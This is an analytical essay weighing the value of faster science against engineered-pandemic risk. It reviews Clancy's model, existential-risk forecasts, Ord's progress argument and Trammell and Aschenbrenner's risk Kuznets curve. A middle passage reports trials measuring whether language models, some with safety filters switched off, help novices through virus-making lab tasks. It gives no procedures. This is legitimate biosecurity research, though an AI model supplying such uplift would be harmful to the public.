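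After an increase in civilian research funding, productivity hardly changed for several years. It then rose slowly, and the effect was clearest 8 to 15 years after the increase. When the extra money raised the government's accumulated stock of research by 1% at its peak, productivity was about 0.2% higher after 15 years. The research stock peaked after 8 to 10 years and had begun to decline modestly by year 15.

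So the gain doesn't vanish as soon as the funding recedes. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether the gain is permanent, because the research stock was still above its normal level when the measurements stopped. Fifteen years is also only half a generation, and less than the 20 years Clancy allows for science to become technology in the richest countries. A permanent gain and one that halved every 30 years could look much the same over such a short period.

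The kind of research matters as well. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that military research led to lasting productivity gains within 15 years. They note that much of this work is secret and that it focuses more on developing products than on basic research, but also that its benefits may take longer to appear. If secrecy is the reason, speeding up military research could bring dangers sooner with less of the lasting civilian benefit that Clancy's calculation assumes.

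Some of the studies they review cover longer periods. Gross and Sampat found that American research programs in the Second World War fueled the postwar growth of technology clusters, and Kantor and Whalley found that NASA's spending on the moon missions had persistent effects on local manufacturing. But these effects are advantages of one place over another. A region can stay ahead for decades by attracting engineers who would otherwise have worked elsewhere, which adds much less to the world's knowledge than to the region's.

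### How far deaths carry forward

The family example probably overstates how long the harm lasts. Its victim is a child who has not yet become a parent, but a pandemic also kills people in their seventies, who would have had no more children, and some younger people who have already had theirs. The average death would therefore prevent fewer later lives than the child's death does, even if nobody else had more children to make up for the deaths.

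Clancy's more realistic model fixes the number of births, so a delay to the time of perils helps only people born before it begins. Once they have all died, the delay helps no later generation, while the harm from lost science continues. He notes that the number of births is roughly constant from 1970 to 2080. That supports the assumption as a forecast, but it doesn't show whether births would hold steady after a catastrophe that killed many young adults. Clancy expects the truth to lie between his two models, and their break-even risks differ only modestly, at about 0.15% in the simpler model and 0.13% in the other.

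An analysis that counts the descendants lost when people die should also count the descendants of people whom science saves. A vaccine that keeps a small child alive adds a line of descent, just as an engineered virus ends one. This makes it hard to assume that harms last forever while benefits fade, the only combination that favors a pause at any level of danger. That combination could still hold if medicine mostly extends the lives of the old while pandemics kill the young. New medical research may well mostly help the old in rich countries, where few children now die, but in poor countries, where child deaths are more common, more of the people medicine saves are future parents.

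## Adding delays, discounting and forecasts of engineered pandemics

The family example counts time in generations, so it can't show how much it matters that the danger may come decades before the benefits. Clancy's full model runs year by year and covers the whole world. He adds up the utility of everyone alive in every future year, once for the world as it is and once for a world where science stops for a year. The difference is the value of a year of science. To draw conclusions about speeding up science, he also has to assume that an extra year of science would be worth about as much as the year lost to the pause.

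### Danger after 15 years, benefits after 74

Clancy wrote his first draft in 2023 and counts years from then. If science continues, the time of perils begins after 15 years, around 2038, and a pause delays it by one year. The benefits of the year of science reach the average person after 74 years, around 2097.

New science takes about 20 years to become technology in the most advanced countries. Clancy gets this figure from how long productivity takes to respond to research funding, and from the scientific articles that patents cite. He then allows 54 years for the technology to spread to the rest of the world, based on how far the world average trails the richest countries. World life expectancy in 2019, for example, matched that of the United States in 1976. Such gaps have averaged about 48 years for health and about 60 for income, and he takes the midpoint. Comin and Mestieri, who tracked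 individual technologies across countries, found a shorter average lag of 44 years.

The danger has no such delay, because a virus made in one country can reach all the others within weeks or months. Clancy therefore treats everybody as exposed once small groups anywhere can make one. That leaves 59 years in which the year of science does only harm.

### Four effects of a year of science

In the simpler version of the model, the difference between the two worlds is the sum of four terms.

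| Effect | Formula | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Peril | −*d* × *n* × Δ | Utility lost between the start of the danger and the arrival of the benefits |
| Income | *P* × (*G* − *g*) × *L′*/(1 − *d*) | Slightly higher incomes in every later year |
| Health | *P* × *u* × [*L* − *L′*/(1 − *d*)] | Years of life gained from better medicine, less those that the extra year of danger still costs after year 74 |
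| Health and income together | *P* × *G* × [*L*² − *L′*²/(1 − *d*)] | The added value of those years of life because people keep getting richer |

The number of people alive today, *n*, is 8.05 billion, and *P* is the discounted population in year 74. Income grows by *G* = 1% in a normal year and by *g* = 0.75% in the year when the pause takes effect. A year of life in year 75 is worth *u* = 2.75 units, compared with 2 today. For each person alive in year 74, *L* is the discounted number of years that they and later generations will live, and *L′* is the corresponding number after a pause. Δ is the discounted utility of years 16 to 74 for each person alive today, about 77 units when *d* is small. The terms with *L′* are divided by 1 − *d* because people in the world with the pause have spent one year less in danger, so slightly more of them are still alive.

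The income effect is the easiest to check. Clancy assumes the population grows by 0.6% a year, reaching 12.5 billion in year 74. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that past trends stop holding, which leaves a 22% chance that they still hold in year 74. Multiplying the population by that chance gives a *P* of about 2.8 billion. *L′* is about 70 years, and a 0.25% rise in income is worth 0.0025 units per person per year. The product of these three numbers is about 490 million units.

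For comparison, an added risk of 0.0385% gives a peril effect of 0.000385 × 8.05 billion × 77, or about 240 million units. The risk also reduces the two health terms, which can turn negative if *d* is large enough. Even the income gain shrinks as *d* rises, because fewer people live to enjoy it.

### From forecasts to a yearly death rate

Clancy takes *d* from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues organized and described in *Forecasting existential risks* (2023). They recruited 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. Up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts answered the questions about engineered pandemics.

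The participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed their forecasts in separate groups, debated them in mixed groups, and finally saw the forecasts and arguments of other groups. They could revise their forecasts at each stage, and they typically spent dozens of hours on the task. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize for it, so the organizers rewarded accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and also rewarded some participants for predicting what the others would say. Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters and experts barely converged despite these discussions.

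In one question, superforecasters and biosecurity experts estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster put it at 1.5% by 2050 and 4% by 2100, and the median biosecurity expert put it at 8% and 10.25%. Clancy needs a yearly death rate, and converting these forecasts into one requires several assumptions.

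Clancy first corrects for AI and other upheavals. A forecaster might give a pandemic by 2100 a low probability only because they expect AI to transform the world before then, but *d* is meant to be the risk while the world stays much as it is. From other answers, Clancy infers that superforecasters put the chance of such an upheaval by 2100 at 3.65% and experts put it at 30.1%. Removing this effect raises the experts' pandemic estimate from 10.25% to 14.62%, but the superforecasters' only from 4% to 4.16%.

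He then assumes that the yearly chance of a pandemic stays low until the time of perils and jumps when it begins. The forecasts for 2030 fix the low rate, and those for 2050 fix the high one, once he has chosen a date for the jump. A later jump has to be bigger to produce the same total by 2050. He chooses 2038 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the experts, which makes the danger fairly large without squeezing it into a few implausibly terrible years. On these dates, the superforecasters' yearly chance of a pandemic that kills over 1% of humanity rises from 0.04% to 0.08%, and the experts' from 0.18% to 0.58%. (Clancy's text also gives 0.53% for the experts, which fits their forecasts better and would lower the final *d* by about a twentieth.)

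The last step is to say how many people die. Clancy assumes that a pandemic in the range from 1% to 10% kills 2% of humanity on average, and that a worse one with survivors kills 20%. For the experts, the yearly chance of dying during the time of perils is then

(0.49% × 2%) + (0.067% × 20%) + (0.023% × 100%) ≈ 0.046%

where the last bracket stands for a pandemic that kills everyone. Subtracting the 0.0075% that they already saw before the perils gives *d* = 0.0385%. The same steps give the superforecasters 0.0041% − 0.0020% = 0.0021%.

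In a world of eight billion people, the superforecasters' rate means about 170,000 extra deaths in an average year, and the experts' rate means about 3.1 million. Covid-19 killed about ten million people in 2021. Clancy calculates that the superforecasters' rate is equivalent to an extra year like 2021 every 48 years, and the experts' rate to one every two and a half years.

More than half of the experts' *d* comes from the small chance that nobody survives, which the basic model treats like any other deaths. Without that chance, their *d* would be about 0.016%.

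Clancy calls these forecasts the best available, but only weak evidence for a time of perils at all. The expert group had only fourteen members, and the expected rise in risk is mostly smaller than the spread of opinion about it. The two medians do cover much of that spread. The experts' median is close to the superforecasters' 90th percentile, so Clancy's pessimistic case also roughly matches the view of a very worried superforecaster. The most worried experts' answers don't fit the model, because they imply that the yearly risk is highest before 2030. To Clancy, this suggests that these experts think the perils have already begun.

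### What a year of science is worth

Clancy reports his results as a return per dollar, dividing the total gain in utility by the roughly $357 billion the world spent on basic research in 2019. He then compares this return with the benefit of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, which is 1/50,000 of a unit. The 490 million units from higher incomes come to about 0.0014 units per dollar, or 68 times the benefit of the gift. With logarithmic utility, that is about as good as giving the dollar to someone who lives on $735 a year.

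| Model | Added yearly risk *d* | Peril | Income | Health | Health and income together | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 0 | 68 | 175 | 88 | 331 |
| Simple | 0.0021% (superforecasters) | −2 | 68 | 173 | 88 | 326 |
| Simple | 0.0385% (experts) | −33 | 65 | 135 | 73 | 239 |
| Simple | 0.1545% (break-even) | −127 | 56 | 34 | 37 | 0 |
| Realistic | None | 0 | 39 | 25 | 5 | 69 |
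| Realistic | 0.0021% (superforecasters) | −1 | 39 | 25 | 5 | 68 |
| Realistic | 0.0385% (experts) | −18 | 39 | 23 | 4 | 48 |
| Realistic | 0.1315% (break-even) | −61 | 37 | 20 | 4 | 0 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The year of science is clearly worth having under either forecast. The break-even risk in the simple model is about 74 times the superforecasters' figure and four times the experts'. Risk that high would mean something like one catastrophe every 320 years that kills half of humanity. Under the experts' forecast, the danger still offsets between a quarter and a third of the value of science.

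Most of the gap in returns arises because, in the simple model, a pause permanently slows population growth. For the realistic model, Clancy uses American life tables, shifted by about 24 years to match the world average, and assumes that a pause sets medicine back by about seven months. With births fixed, the population levels off at around 13 billion.

The realistic version cuts the health effect from 175 to 25. It also nearly eliminates the joint effect of health and income, which came largely from extra people living in a rich and distant future. Income gains fall too, because fewer people are alive to receive them.

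The break-even risk falls by only 15% because the harm also shrinks. A death no longer removes descendants from every later year, and the peril effect at the experts' forecast shrinks from −33 to −18. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal to a funder comparing science with other causes, but much less to one who only wants to know whether faster science does net harm.

Clancy prefers the realistic model and a return of about 60, because the model fits population forecasts better and depends less on the far future. Its health gains are also worth about two-thirds as much as its income gains, which is close to the economist William Nordhaus's finding that longer lives have been worth about as much as all other growth in consumption. In the simple model, health gains are worth two and a half times as much as income gains.

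### A discount rate that works as a horizon

The 2% discount rate is Clancy's estimate of the yearly chance that the world leaves its present epistemic regime. Most of this, 1.6 percentage points, comes from the chance of AI that transforms society. He adds 0.08 points for extinction from other causes and 0.3 for a break in economic growth, which has happened about once in 300 years. The charity evaluator GiveWell uses 1.4% for a similar purpose.

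A rate like this reduces the weight of later effects gradually, with no cutoff date. At 2%, effects in year 15 keep 74% of their weight and effects in year 74 keep 22%. At 5%, they keep 46% and 2%, so a death in year 15, when the danger begins, counts about 20 times as much as a death that science prevents in year 74, when its benefits arrive. Clancy gives a break-even risk only for 2%. The other values below come from using other rates in his formula for the simple model.

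| Yearly chance that past trends stop being a guide | Weight in year 15 | Weight in year 74 | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 48% | 0.42% |
| 2% | 74% | 22% | 0.1545% |
| 5% | 46% | 2% | 0.014% |
| 6.7% | 35% | 0.6% | 0.004% |

Changing the health model moved the break-even risk by 15%, but raising the rate from 2% to 5% cuts it by about 90%. At 5%, the break-even risk is still above the superforecasters' *d* but below the experts'. It falls below the experts' *d* at a rate of about 3.6%, which isn't far from what some informed people believed when Clancy wrote. Members of an Open Philanthropy panel put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at anything from about 10% to 45%. The top of that range is equivalent to 2.9% a year, or 3.3% with Clancy's other two risks included. The last row of the table assumes an even chance that the world will change beyond recognition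 within ten years. At that rate, even the superforecasters' *d* is about half of the break-even risk.

These break-even risks are low because the later benefits are uncertain, not because they are expected to vanish. A person who uses 6.7% has concluded that the foreseeable effects of a year of science are mostly bad, because most of the good effects arrive after the foreseeable period ends.

Clancy also simplifies by having all the benefits arrive in year 74. They would actually arrive gradually over many decades, so this understates their weight. If half of them came after 20 years and half after 128, the average delay would still be 74 years, but they would keep 37% of their weight at a 2% discount rate instead of 22%. At 5% they would keep 18% instead of 2%, a proportionally much larger difference. The true break-even risk at high discount rates is therefore probably well above the figures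 in the table, although still lower than at 2%.

From the tournament's answers, Clancy estimates a yearly chance of leaving the regime of between 0.05% and 0.7%, which would make the discount rate much lower than 2%. He thinks this range is too low because the forecasts stop at 2100 and cover only a few kinds of upheaval. The simple model also has no finite answer for most of that range, because the population grows by 0.6% a year, which is faster than any discount rate below 0.6% can offset.

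Ignoring all effects after a fixed year counts against science more than any of these discount rates does. Anyone who stopped counting before year 74 would find only harm, and would reject the year of science however small the danger. With Clancy's 2% rate, the benefits make up for the harm by about year 76 using the superforecasters' *d*, and by about year 110 using the experts'. A government that considered only the first 30 years of a research program's effects would wrongly conclude in both cases that the program does more harm than good, at least if it counted benefits to the average person in the world.

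### If a pause would come too late

Clancy tests how much the starting date matters by assuming that the time of perils begins next year unless science stops now, a worst case he considers implausible. The return in the simple model falls from 239 to 227 at the experts' forecast and hardly changes at the superforecasters'. The break-even risk falls from 0.1545% to 0.132%. The change is small because people who die in the extra year of danger are missing from every later year too, so starting 14 years earlier adds 14 years to a loss that already lasts for many decades.

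It matters much more whether a pause could still delay the danger at all. If it can't, the same number of people are exposed for the same time whether or not science stops. The return is then 330 using the superforecasters' forecast and 305 using the experts', and it stays positive for any *d* below 100%. The deaths still happen, but they are no longer a reason to slow down.

A pause would come too late if the time of perils had already begun, or if scientists had already published everything an attacker needs except AI good enough to make it usable. Academic research has little effect on the pace of AI progress, so pausing it would not delay such AI for long.

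Clancy's dates make this second possibility plausible. If science takes 20 years to become technology, a technology that arrives in 2038 depends on science from around 2018, so a pause in 2023 would come too late to delay it. Twenty years is a rule of thumb, and some discoveries go into use much faster. But his main results assume that the pause delays the danger by a full year, which is the assumption least favorable to science.

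Clancy's evidence that AI could supply what was missing comes from a 2023 study by Soice and colleagues, which showed how a language model could tutor someone interested in biological weapons. Critics objected that the study hadn't compared the model with an ordinary web search. Clancy expected the models to improve, but he didn't know how far anyone could get without the practical skill that people learn by working in a laboratory.

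Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) have since made the missing comparison in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half could use the internet, and the others also had the leading language models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

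The trial had too few successes to rule out a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored.

The result may not hold for newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so lack of hands-on skill was only part of the explanation. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Nobody has shown yet that better advice would help more novices finish, and repeating the trial with current models would be the obvious way to find out.

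The trial found that AI had not opened the way for novices by mid-2025, but this is weaker evidence against the "too late" case than it first appears, because the participants were attempting known procedures. A shortage of skill and good advice stopped them, and a year without new science would not have changed that. This suggests that a pause would do little to delay the danger from pathogens that scientists already know how to make. The trial does not support the same conclusion about viruses worse than any in nature, which may well depend on discoveries that nobody has made.

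### Forecasts since the tournament

The tournament ended shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and its participants underestimated how quickly AI would improve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. If participants were equally wrong about how soon AI would help attackers, *d* might be too low or the starting date too late, although AI could also speed up vaccine development.

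Newer surveys cover AI directly, but for much smaller disasters. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The tournament's question was about 80 million deaths or more, so the two sets of forecasts can't be compared directly.

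The estimates can be compared indirectly by calculating how deadly the extra epidemics would have to be. If the yearly chance of an epidemic rises by 1.2 percentage points, each extra epidemic would have to kill 14 million people on average to match the superforecasters' *d*, and about 260 million to match the experts'. To reach the break-even risk in Clancy's realistic model, each would have to kill nearly 900 million on average.

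*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a far lower toll from such attacks. It models a lone attacker with a science degree, and assumes that AI enables another 10% of such graduates to produce a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about 1.4 million per epidemic. This gives a *d* of 0.00015%, a fourteenth of the superforecasters' figure. The estimate excludes states and organized groups, and damage is higher in scenarios where AI also helps discover new viruses.

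The laboratory trial changed opinion only slightly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict its outcome. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with language models would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. The forecasters first put the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage at 0.3%, then lowered it to 0.2% after learning the results. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that a quarter of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without it. The middle half of their first-round estimates of the outbreak risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range for an event only a few years away.

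## Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

In Clancy's model, bringing science forward by a year always adds a year of danger, because the time of perils starts a year sooner and never ends. But if better technology eventually ends the perils, bringing science forward by a year also ends them a year sooner, so it adds no extra time in danger. The total risk, meaning the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, could then stay the same or even fall.

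### Whether progress brings the end forward

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines that all progress, moral and political as well as scientific, happens a year earlier. He represents humanity's quality of life as a curve *v*(*t*) that starts today, at *t* = 0, and stops at *E*, when humanity ends. The area under the curve is the value of the future. Advancing progress by a year shifts the curve one year to the left, so people at any time live as well as they would otherwise have lived a year later.

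Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a more technical chapter, cuts the area into three pieces. *A* is the coming year, *B* is everything from then until *E*, and *C* is the year that would have followed *E* if humanity had lasted a little longer. Without the acceleration, the future is worth *A* + *B*. With it, people skip *A* and start on *B* at once. If humanity still ends at *E*, they have a year left over, in which they get *C*, so the change is

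(B + C) − (A + B) = C − A ≈ v(E) − v(0)

If the end also comes a year sooner, they never get *C*, and the change is

B − (A + B) = −A ≈ −v(0)

Both approximations treat quality of life as constant within a year. Ord estimates that they are within 5% of the true areas as long as quality changes by less than 5% a year. His essay reaches the same results in words rather than formulas. If the date of humanity's end is fixed, faster progress replaces a year like the present with another year like humanity's last. If faster progress also brings the end forward, it is like skipping a good early track on an album, because the listener reaches the better songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

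Suppose life just before humanity ends is ten times as good as life now. Advancing progress by one year would gain the equivalent of nine present years if the end date stays fixed, but lose one present year if the end also comes a year earlier. Neither figure depends on how long humanity lasts or what happens in between.

A permanently faster pace is different, because its effect grows with the length of the future. Suppose quality of life rises steadily from 1 to 10 over 1,000 years. Making everything happen 1% faster gains the equivalent of about 45 years at the present quality of life if the date of humanity's end is fixed, but loses about 54 if the end also comes sooner. Ord doubts that many inventions permanently quicken the pace, for much the same reason that Beckstead gave about the light bulb, which is that someone else would have invented it later. Even agriculture began independently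 in at least five places.

Ord's examples of endings whose timing doesn't depend on technological progress are the sun burning out, an asteroid strike and a supervolcano eruption. Others, such as decadence, exhausted resources or a nuclear war, might come sooner if progress were faster. Economists call the first kind exogenous and the second endogenous. Ord doesn't say which is more likely, and he stresses that he isn't calling progress bad. He objects that historians have shown in detail how progress improved people's lives, but hardly anyone has asked whether it also shortens humanity's future.

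If *p* is the probability that the end date is fixed, the expected change from a year of progress is *p* × *v*(*E*) − *v*(0), where *v*(*E*) is the value of the final year and *v*(0) is the value of a year now. Progress is therefore worth having when *p* is greater than *v*(0)/*v*(*E*). Ord gives the example of final years ten times as good as present ones, for which a 10% chance is enough. He thinks this is a promising way to save the case for progress, but it requires the final years to be better than present ones. If civilization has been declining for centuries when an asteroid destroys it, its last year may be no better than ours, and a year of progress would then gain nothing even if the date is fixed.

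### Discounting and other replies to Ord

Ord thinks economists have missed the problem because their models usually let progress continue forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward. He compares this to a Ponzi scheme, with a debt that never falls due. Many models also discount later welfare simply because it is later, and this can turn his loss into a gain. Let ρ be the yearly discount rate and *V* the discounted value of the future. If the end moves with progress, a one-year lead changes *V* by about

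ρV − v(0)

The first term is the benefit of getting everything a year sooner, and the second is the year that people skip. If quality of life rises by 1% a year, the discount rate is 2% and humanity's end is far away, *V* is about 100 times *v*(0). The lead then produces a gain equal to one year at today's quality of life, whereas without discounting it produces a loss of the same size. Humanity still ends a year early, but so far in the future that, after discounting, the lost year counts for almost nothing.

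Ord replies that this defends progress only on grounds of impatience, and calls it "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". His objection should trouble anyone who claims that progress makes the world better.

Clancy discounts the future only because it is uncertain, so he can't be accused of impatience. But if progress makes humanity end sooner, the loss probably comes after past trends have stopped being a guide, and his calculation leaves out any change in that period.

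One could also object that a lead gained today will fade long before humanity ends. In that case the end date won't move, but most of the gains won't last either. The argument also doesn't require all later events to happen exactly one year earlier. Suppose progress is erratic and the world is moving from one level of development to the next. The value of its future is the value of the time spent getting there plus the value of everything afterwards. A jump to the next level removes the first part. If the world was sure to reach that level anyway, and what happens afterwards depends only on the level reached, the jump is a loss however unpredictable the rest of history may be.

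The loss also depends on the skipped year being good. Someone who thinks the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs everything good in human life would put *v*(0) below zero and would be glad to skip a year. Ord's chapter allows for this view, but few advocates of progress would want to rely on it.

In practice, nobody can advance everything at once. A grant or a visa reform speeds up some fields and leaves others alone. Ord accepts this, but argues that if advancing everything is bad and advancing some parts is good, then advancing the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything. He suspects that these parts include much of science and economic growth. He also leaves open that progress is better than stagnation, which would give people who think progress is fragile a reason to protect it, but would not show that a world already making progress should go faster.

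### Less time at each dangerous level

Nuclear war is a poor example of an end that progress brings forward, because the weapons already exist and a crisis could start a war in any year they are around. This is a state risk, so a world that skips a year also skips that year's chance of war. Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote, and says in his chapter that it could make a year's lead good again.

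His definitions are enough to show when. Let *h* be the chance of catastrophe in the coming year, *V* the expected value of the future, and *V*₁ the value of the future to a world that has already reached next year's position. Then *V* = *A* + (1 − *h*)*V*₁, because people live through the coming year and reach the next position only if they survive. Jumping there now changes the value of the future by

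V₁ − V ≈ hV − v(0)

This is the discounting formula with the hazard rate in place of the discount rate. Skipping a dangerous year has the same effect in the calculation as impatience, but doesn't treat later people as less important. If the hazard rate *h* is 0.1%, the lead is a gain whenever the expected future is worth more than 1,000 years like the present one.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner build a general model of this, in which they ask only how likely humanity is to survive, leaving aside how good the years are. The hazard rate depends on the level of technology, *A* (no longer Ord's first piece of the area), which rises without limit. The chance of never having a man-made catastrophe is *e*^(−*X*), where *X* is the sum of the hazard rates over all future time:

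X = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ h(A) × (1/speed) dA

The second form adds up the same risk by level of technology instead of by date. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there, which is one divided by the speed of progress. A hazard of 0.1% a year for 100 years gives a 9.5% risk. If the world crosses the same levels in 50 years, the risk is 4.9%.

This holds even if the next levels of technology are more dangerous than the present one. Faster progress then raises the hazard at first, and people alive at the time might well conclude that it was a mistake, but the world has to pass through those levels anyway. The lead over the old path must last, however, because a brief move to a more dangerous level, followed by a return to that path, only adds risk.

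Stopping progress is the worst option in this model, because any constant yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to its 1924 state. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and repeating this enough times would presumably end in disaster.

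The result holds only if danger falls fast enough for *X* to be finite. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain with or without a one-time lead. The result also requires everything that affects the danger to speed up together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, technology makes the world riskier while safety improves over time, regardless of the state of technology. In a version of this example, humanity has a 13.5% chance of surviving forever if technology grows with the square root of time, but no chance if it grows slightly faster than linearly. Clancy's philanthropist faced a milder form of this problem, because a weapon arrived a year early and a protective technology didn't.

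A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that the argument works when the world is still fairly safe and the peak of danger is very high. The formula partly supports this. A one-time lead removes a year at today's hazard rate but leaves the peak unchanged. If today's hazard is 0.001% and the peak will be 10%, the lead lowers total risk by at most 0.001 percentage points, and the world reaches the peak a year sooner. Progress would have to be faster during the peak to shorten it. The commenter also thought that people worried about extinction mostly want to raise the share of resources spent on safety, which they can do without slowing growth.

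### Why richer people buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation for why the danger might eventually fall starts from how people's priorities change as they get richer. Aschenbrenner's solo 2019 draft traces the idea to the economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones. In 2007 they showed that, on common assumptions about preferences, people benefit less from each further purchase as they consume more, so extra days of life become more valuable compared with extra spending on any one day. In 2016 Jones showed how this can lead a society to accept slower growth than it could have in exchange for safety.

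The strength of this effect depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, as in Clancy's model, and doubling someone's consumption halves the value of another dollar. When γ is 1.5, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, that value falls by about 65%. In their example, a year of life is worth four years of consumption today, and would be worth about 6.5 if people were twice as rich and 10 if they were four times as rich. In Clancy's model, doubling income raises the value of a year of life only from 2 to 2.7 years of consumption.

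The model has two main equations. Consumption is

C = A × x

where *x* is the share of potential consumption that society allows itself. The rest goes on safety, either as spending, for instance on detecting pandemics, or as consumption lost because a government has banned a risky process. The hazard rate is

h = k × A^α × x^β

where *k* is a constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is above zero, so technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy responds. They also assume that β is greater than α, which means that a society could always lower the danger by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. Without this, only giving up consumption altogether could prevent a catastrophe. Finally, β is above 1, so the first sacrifices for safety do the most good.

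A planner chooses *x* to make people's discounted welfare as high as possible. Once it is worth giving up any consumption, the best choice satisfies

C^(1 − γ) = β × h × v

where *v* now stands for the value of civilization's future. The left side is the benefit of a small percentage increase in consumption, and the right side is the harm it does by raising the risk of losing that future. While people are poor, the left side is larger even at full consumption, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the danger grows with technology. Later, if γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer while *v* levels off, so *h* has to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

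The planner doesn't need to care much about the distant future. In the main simulation, the discount rate is 2%, technology grows by 2% a year, α is 1 and β is 2. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and sets today's hazard rate at 0.1%. The hazard rate rises by 2% a year until about 2049 and then declines, eventually by 0.4% a year. Humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, and a ten-year leap forward today raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

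Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of these values, including the date of the peak, to make the curve easy to see, so the figures are not forecasts. In the long run *x* falls by 1.2% a year, which is a larger sacrifice than it sounds. After two centuries at that rate, people would consume only about a tenth as much as technology allowed. They would still get richer, but by 0.8% a year instead of 2%.

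Faster growth also lowers risk by making the future more valuable. If the planner expects growth to speed up, it may be worth spending more on safety now, before anyone is richer. Slow growth has the opposite effect. With the values used in the simulation, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if technology grows faster than the fifth power of time, so a permanent switch from exponential to linear growth would eventually make catastrophe certain.

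Survival also requires γ to be above 1. With Clancy's logarithmic utility, which sets γ to 1, the hazard falls too slowly. On the simulation's other values, it would eventually be about one divided by the number of years elapsed, so a world that had reached year 1,000 would have only a one-in-ten chance of reaching year 10,000. This matters little for Clancy, whose discount rate gives almost no weight to anything so distant. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's most hopeful result requires γ to be above 1, and Clancy, working on the same question, chose a value just outside that range. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several estimates above 1 from macroeconomics and finance.

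Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft reached similar conclusions with a more complicated model. It had separate industries for consumption goods and safety goods, each with its own scientists, and a hazard rate of

h = k × C^ε × H^(−β)

where *H* is the total output of safety goods. The outcome depended on ε − β, which measures how the danger changes when both industries grow in proportion. If it was negative, risk fell to zero even with a fixed share of resources for safety. If it was moderately positive, risk rose and then fell. If it was large and new ideas became hard enough to find, nobody could avert a catastrophe in the end. By the 2024 version, technology follows a given path and the planner chooses only *x*. The newer version also studies a faster pace of technology itself, whereas the older one sped up population growth and so produced more researchers.

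The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the older model because the danger in it comes from consumption. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, a forum account of his paper, he thinks the most worrying risks come from technology, so a rich society has less reason to expect that consuming less will make it safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their 2024 model, in which technology raises the hazard directly, withstands this objection. But the model still assumes that β is greater than α. That seems reasonable for factories and reactors, which a government can close. It is less obvious for a published method of making a virus, which remains known even if people consume less. Spending would have to improve protection, such as early detection and vaccines, faster than new knowledge helped attackers.

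### Danger that comes with each invention

Some dangers arise when people first try something out. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one that destroys civilization. For a transition risk like this, the time spent at each level doesn't matter, and a faster pace has no obvious advantage. To cover such cases, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well:

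h = k × A^α × speed^ζ × x^β

Without policy, the total risk from advancing through a given range of technology is then proportional to speed^(ζ − 1), because faster progress raises the danger per year but reduces the number of years it takes. The table shows the effect of doubling the speed over a stretch of progress that carries a 9.5% risk at the present speed.

| ζ | What it means | Total risk at double speed |
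|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pure state risk | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | Doubling the speed raises yearly danger by 41% | 6.8% |
| 1 | Each invention carries its own fixed risk | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | Doubling the speed nearly triples yearly danger | 13.2% |
| 2 | Doubling the speed quadruples yearly danger | 18.1% |

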